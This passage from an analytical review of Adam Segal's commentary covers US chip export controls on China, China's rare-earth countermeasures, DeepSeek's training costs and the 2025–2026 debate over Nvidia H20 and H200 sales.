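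Chip controls were only part of the reason for the April measure. Combs (2025), in testimony to a US congressional commission, explained it mainly as a response to tariffs. China sells more to the United States than it buys, so matching American tariffs hurts it more, and it used rare earths to offset that disadvantage. Camba (2025), in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, names both tariffs and chip controls as causes.

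In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and, for the first time, claimed control over foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, called this a close copy of American methods, including the foreign direct product rule. Michael Froman, Segal's colleague and the president of CFR, wrote that China could make it "vastly harder to build the chips" of the future. The economist Robin Brooks disagreed that China had the upper hand and thought it might be escalating because tariffs had badly hurt its exporters.

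Segal was not alone in missing this. CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* found that American policymakers had often targeted Chinese weak points without fully anticipating retaliation. Segal's omission matters because mineral controls can affect American policy immediately, whereas self-reliance takes decades. After Xi and Trump met in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States did the same with its affiliates rule. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS extended the American suspension to the same date that day. The matching dates strongly suggest that each government is suspending its controls in exchange for the other doing the same.

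China's April 2025 licensing restrictions remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, but the ban still applies to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

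## The October 2022 rules, DeepSeek and the return of chip sales, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended chip controls from particular Chinese companies to the whole country. Segal gave his fullest assessment of the new rules in the February 2025 podcast on DeepSeek, which had just released a model competitive with American ones. He thought it was too early to tell whether the controls would succeed, though they were already having an effect. Since then, the Trump administration has tightened the rules, loosened them and tightened them again.

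### What the October 2022 rules covered

The rules restricted AI chips, chipmaking tools and the work of Americans in Chinese fabs. The law firm Gibson Dunn called the combined result "an effective embargo" in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022). Part of the policy was already public. Nvidia and AMD had learned of limits on their best AI chips by 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

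BIS used two measurements to decide which chips needed a licence. One was a processing score, which multiplied the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The other was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must constantly share their results. A chip needed a licence if its score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

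Whether the tool controls applied depended mainly on what the Chinese fab produced. They covered fabs making processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS also listed 11 types of advanced equipment. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, there was no foreign substitute for US technology in these types of equipment.

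American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed a licence to help such a fab, even if they supplied nothing made in the United States. A week later, Segal (2022) reported in *Cyber Week in Review*, CFR's weekly news digest, that Lam Research and KLA had suspended work with Yangtze Memory. ASML had told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rules.

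### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia kept the full processing power of its best chips and reduced only the link speed. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rules? | Under the 2023 rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
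| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No, until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Yes |

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a measure of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area, to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine. The licence requirement now applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, so they could no longer avoid the rules by buying through foreign subsidiaries. BIS also required licences for exports to more than 40 other countries, because chips might pass through them to China.

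Nvidia responded with the H20. According to ECIPE, a European trade policy institute, its score is just below 2,400, where a lower tier of controls begins, and its density is also under the limit. The H20 has roughly a seventh of the H100's processing power but slightly more memory, which makes it poor for training large models but good for running them.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The United States still had to persuade the other main toolmaking countries, Japan and the Netherlands, to join the controls. Both agreed in principle in December 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported. Japan began restricting 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Dutch rules on ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines took effect that September.

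Chris McGuire, a CFR colleague of Segal's, later explained that the United States had to restrict its own chips first because allied governments had asked why they should refuse to sell China chipmaking tools if China could simply buy the chips from American companies.

Segal (2023), in *Cyber Week in Review*, called Dutch participation "essential to the success of the controls" because only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines. But the Dutch were already withholding those machines from China. The agreement mattered more for the older deep ultraviolet machines, which SMIC uses to make 7-nanometre chips. Apart from such digests, Segal is not known to have commented at the time on the October 2022 rules or the 2023 revision.

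### DeepSeek's $6 million model

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Investors had assumed that such models required enormous spending on Nvidia's best chips, and Nvidia briefly lost about $600 billion in market value. Segal told Lindsay that R1 had shaken assumptions about how AI develops, how far ahead the United States was and whether American policy could slow China down. But he thought calling this a "Sputnik moment" was an exaggeration.

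Much of the shock came from a report that the model had cost only $6 million. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, which comes to $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

The calculation leaves out earlier research, experiments with other designs, staff and the price of the company's own computers. It also leaves out the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost only $294,000. Segal said analysts had found that the $6 million covered only "the last stage of the training". That description is misleading because the figure covered V3's whole final training run, including the initial training on a huge body of text, which took about 96 percent of the training hours.

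Segal put DeepSeek's full investment at about $1.3 billion, which he gave as 300 times more than the $6 million, but it is only about 217 times as much. The two amounts also measure different things, since a company can use its computers for many models. But Segal was right that DeepSeek did not show that anyone with $10 million could build a competitive model.

Segal also mentioned an outside estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia processors, and OpenAI's belief that DeepSeek had trained its model partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This practice, called distillation, broke OpenAI's terms of use, though Segal said it was common in the field. Both points suggested that DeepSeek depended more on American technology than the first reports implied.

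### Too early to judge

Lindsay asked Segal about the criticisms that Washington had failed to enforce the controls and that they were futile because they pushed China to develop its own technology. On the first, Segal pointed out that the government had repeatedly revised the rules to close loopholes. He thought this was normal, since officials rarely get the technical details right the first time and hardware controls take a while to work. The last Biden measures partly addressed cloud computing, which let Chinese companies train models on advanced chips without buying them.

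The chips DeepSeek used support his caution. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and could sell to China until October 2023. R1 was therefore good evidence that the first version of the rules had a serious loophole, but weak evidence about how well the replacement rules worked.

Segal's main evidence that the controls were working was that DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, had named chips as the company's biggest constraint. Segal presented this as Liang's view even after the breakthrough. But Liang's best-known remark on the subject, that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not money, dates from July 2024, six months before R1. It shows that the controls were hurting DeepSeek then, but not that Liang still considered chips the biggest constraint after the company had found ways to use fewer of them.

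Segal also argued that the controls should not be judged only by whether a Chinese company could build one impressive model. He cited Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who thinks Americans pay too much attention to breakthroughs and too little to diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. Segal said electricity changed war through its many ordinary uses, not through "electric ray guns". Ordinary uses of AI will also need chips, so a shortage could slow China even if its best models are good.

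This argument is strong when applied to running models, since every additional user needs computing power. But diffusion also depends on skilled workers and on companies willing to change how they operate, which chip controls hardly affect. DeepSeek's efficiency also weakens the controls' effect on diffusion, because a model that needs fewer chips is easier to spread. Segal said that lower costs would make AI more accessible, especially in developing countries.

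Segal thought the second criticism had "a grain of truth". Chinese professors used to look down on working with companies and did mostly theoretical research. The controls had put universities under heavy pressure to help industry, and state laboratories were also building ties with companies. He expected this to make China more innovative in the long term. He gave no figures, and Beijing had been pressing for self-reliance since well before 2022, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the controls caused.

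### Between the two camps

Critics of the controls went further than Segal. CEPA, a US policy institute, published an argument that the controls had hurt American exporters, accelerated Chinese chip innovation and exposed the United States to retaliation over minerals. Scissors and Wong (2026) took the opposing side, accusing Washington of protecting loopholes that China exploits, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute.

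The two sides disagree mainly about what DeepSeek would have done with more chips. A shortage of chips probably encouraged the company to write more efficient software. But efficient software and more chips are useful together, and American companies could adopt DeepSeek's published methods while keeping their advantage in hardware. Segal accepted that the controls both slow China and push it to innovate, and he apparently thought the delay was worth having.

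Segal did not think controls were enough, and said that even their supporters believed the United States had to "continue running faster". Wessner (2026) takes much the same position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, so Washington should combine targeted restrictions with investment at home.

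Segal had set out part of the domestic agenda in November 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence Priorities for the Next Administration*, a paper written with Elbaum that does not mention export controls. They wanted a federal AI commission that could inspect systems and order recalls, as the government already does with cars. They also wanted faster permits for energy projects and more money for university research. The National Science Foundation spent just over $800 million on AI-related research in 2023, while OpenAI's costs for training and running its models could reach $7 billion in 2024.

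In the podcast, Segal expected the United States to stay at the cutting edge of AI for another five to ten years. But he doubted that any lead would last long, because models spread quickly. If so, the value of controls that delay China by a year or two depends mainly on what the United States does with that time.

### The case for selling, and the case against

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The department agreed in July to grant licences, and in August the administration made them conditional on Nvidia paying the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent.

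Supporters of sales argue first that a ban helps Huawei. If Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to write their software for Chinese chips, and their money pays for the next generation of those chips. Pan (2025), in *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism*, reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, defended the H20 decision on these grounds. Supporters also argue that American firms need the revenue. ITIF, a technology policy institute, supported keeping advanced chips out of Chinese military systems but thought American firms could not dominate AI without access to global markets.

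Segal moderated a CFR briefing the day after the H200 announcement, recorded in CFR's *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. He raised an argument he associated with David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, that the United States should "flood the zone" so that as many people as possible use its technology. When he said there seemed to be a broad consensus against the decision, he was describing the panel's view, not his own.

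All four panellists opposed the sale. McGuire said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that Huawei's published plans included nothing comparable until 2028. He agreed with the goal of spreading American technology, but thought this should mean American models on American cloud services, and that selling chips to Chinese cloud companies would help them compete with those services. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, he estimated that the sales could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone.

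Rush Doshi, who directs CFR's China Strategy Initiative, rejected the revenue argument. TSMC makes chips for American and Chinese customers in the same fabs, so each chip sold to China could mean one fewer for an American buyer who would have paid for it. Doshi's point is convincing for the H200 as long as supply is short. It applies less well to the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, as the $5.5 billion charge shows.

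Panelists also made some good arguments for selling. Michael Horowitz, a CFR fellow and University of Pennsylvania professor, said that if AI competition lasts a generation, no single chip is critical. McGuire pointed out that a modest number of H200s would matter much less than a very large number, because computing power comes from combining chips. Jessica Brandt, also a CFR fellow, thought the United States should rent computing power to China, since it could cut off a customer at any time.

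The dependence argument is weaker in the long run than its supporters suggest. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) argues this, and Horowitz noted that China had used subsidies and stolen technology to keep its own companies in business in many other industries. But dependence for a few years might still have some value, since the controls are also only meant to gain time.

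Horowitz also worried that if Washington sold advanced chips for money, the Dutch and Japanese might ask why their companies should keep giving up tool sales. McGuire thought the United States could still block Dutch tools that contain American technology, though allies would resent it.

### Beijing's response

In January 2026 BIS changed its regulations to allow H200 sales. For chips up to a set level of performance, it would review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. A laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and a seller's shipments to China cannot exceed half of what it ships to American customers. Because the chips enter the United States for testing, the government can collect its 25 percent as an import tariff.

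Chinese authorities had told the country's companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings. They also kept out the H200, and in April 2026 DeepSeek announced a move to Huawei chips, according to the South China Morning Post. Six days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called that prospect "a horrible outcome" for the United States. The deadlock continued through Trump's visit to Beijing, where the US trade representative said the two sides had not discussed chip controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

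Doshi had interpreted China's refusal of the H20 as bargaining that won it an offer of the much better H200. This may be right, but China refused the H200 too, which suggests that protecting Huawei's market was also an important goal. If so, both sides of the American debate overestimated how much Washington's decision would change. Because China refused to import the chips, allowing their sale could neither make it dependent on them nor give it much extra computing power.

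The situation may be changing. In November 2026 a House committee said the government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters story listed by CFR. Approval does not guarantee delivery, and Beijing can still block imports. But McGuire was worried about sales on this scale, which is more than 400 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

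### Remote access and smuggling

The November 2026 rule addresses the cloud loophole that Segal had mentioned 21 months earlier. According to Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, it restricts China's remote access to advanced computing power. The rule fits Segal's description of officials closing gaps as they find them, but the combined policy is odd because Washington is approving chip sales that it cannot take back while restricting rentals that it could cut off later.

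Smuggling is the other major gap. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, federal prosecutors in Texas publicised a case involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, as ChinaTalk's *Trump to Sell H200s to China* recounts. At the briefing, Segal asked what this implied about how coherent the controls were. Horowitz thought the simplest explanation was that one part of the government had not told another about its plans.

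By November 2026, US agencies had said that they opened an investigation into Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, in 2024, and a group of national security and AI figures had urged the Justice Department to examine what Nvidia knew about smuggling. Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed smuggling was taking place, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, 2026).

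*Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published the day before the hearing, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly. Rhodium thinks a middle path is more likely.

### Segal in 2026

Segal is not known to have commented on the H20 and H200 decisions or the 2026 rules, but he has written about the computing gap that the controls are meant to preserve. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 essay, he put the American share of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent. He thought the gap between the leading AI powers, including China, and other countries could widen if progress continues to require huge amounts of computing power and AI systems begin to improve themselves.

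Experts disagree about whether computing power will remain so important. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal found that 46 percent expected only a few actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected dozens of countries and other groups to have that ability. Brandt and Segal think the second group expects better algorithms or chips to make such models cheap. Chip controls would then be much less effective.

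In his January 2026 contribution to the collection by McGuire and colleagues, Segal warned that Chinese chipmakers may overstate their progress because of political pressure at home, or understate it to avoid attention from abroad. He thought diffusion could matter more than cutting-edge innovation in 2026 but was harder to measure. This is a problem for his 2025 argument, which relied partly on the controls slowing diffusion.
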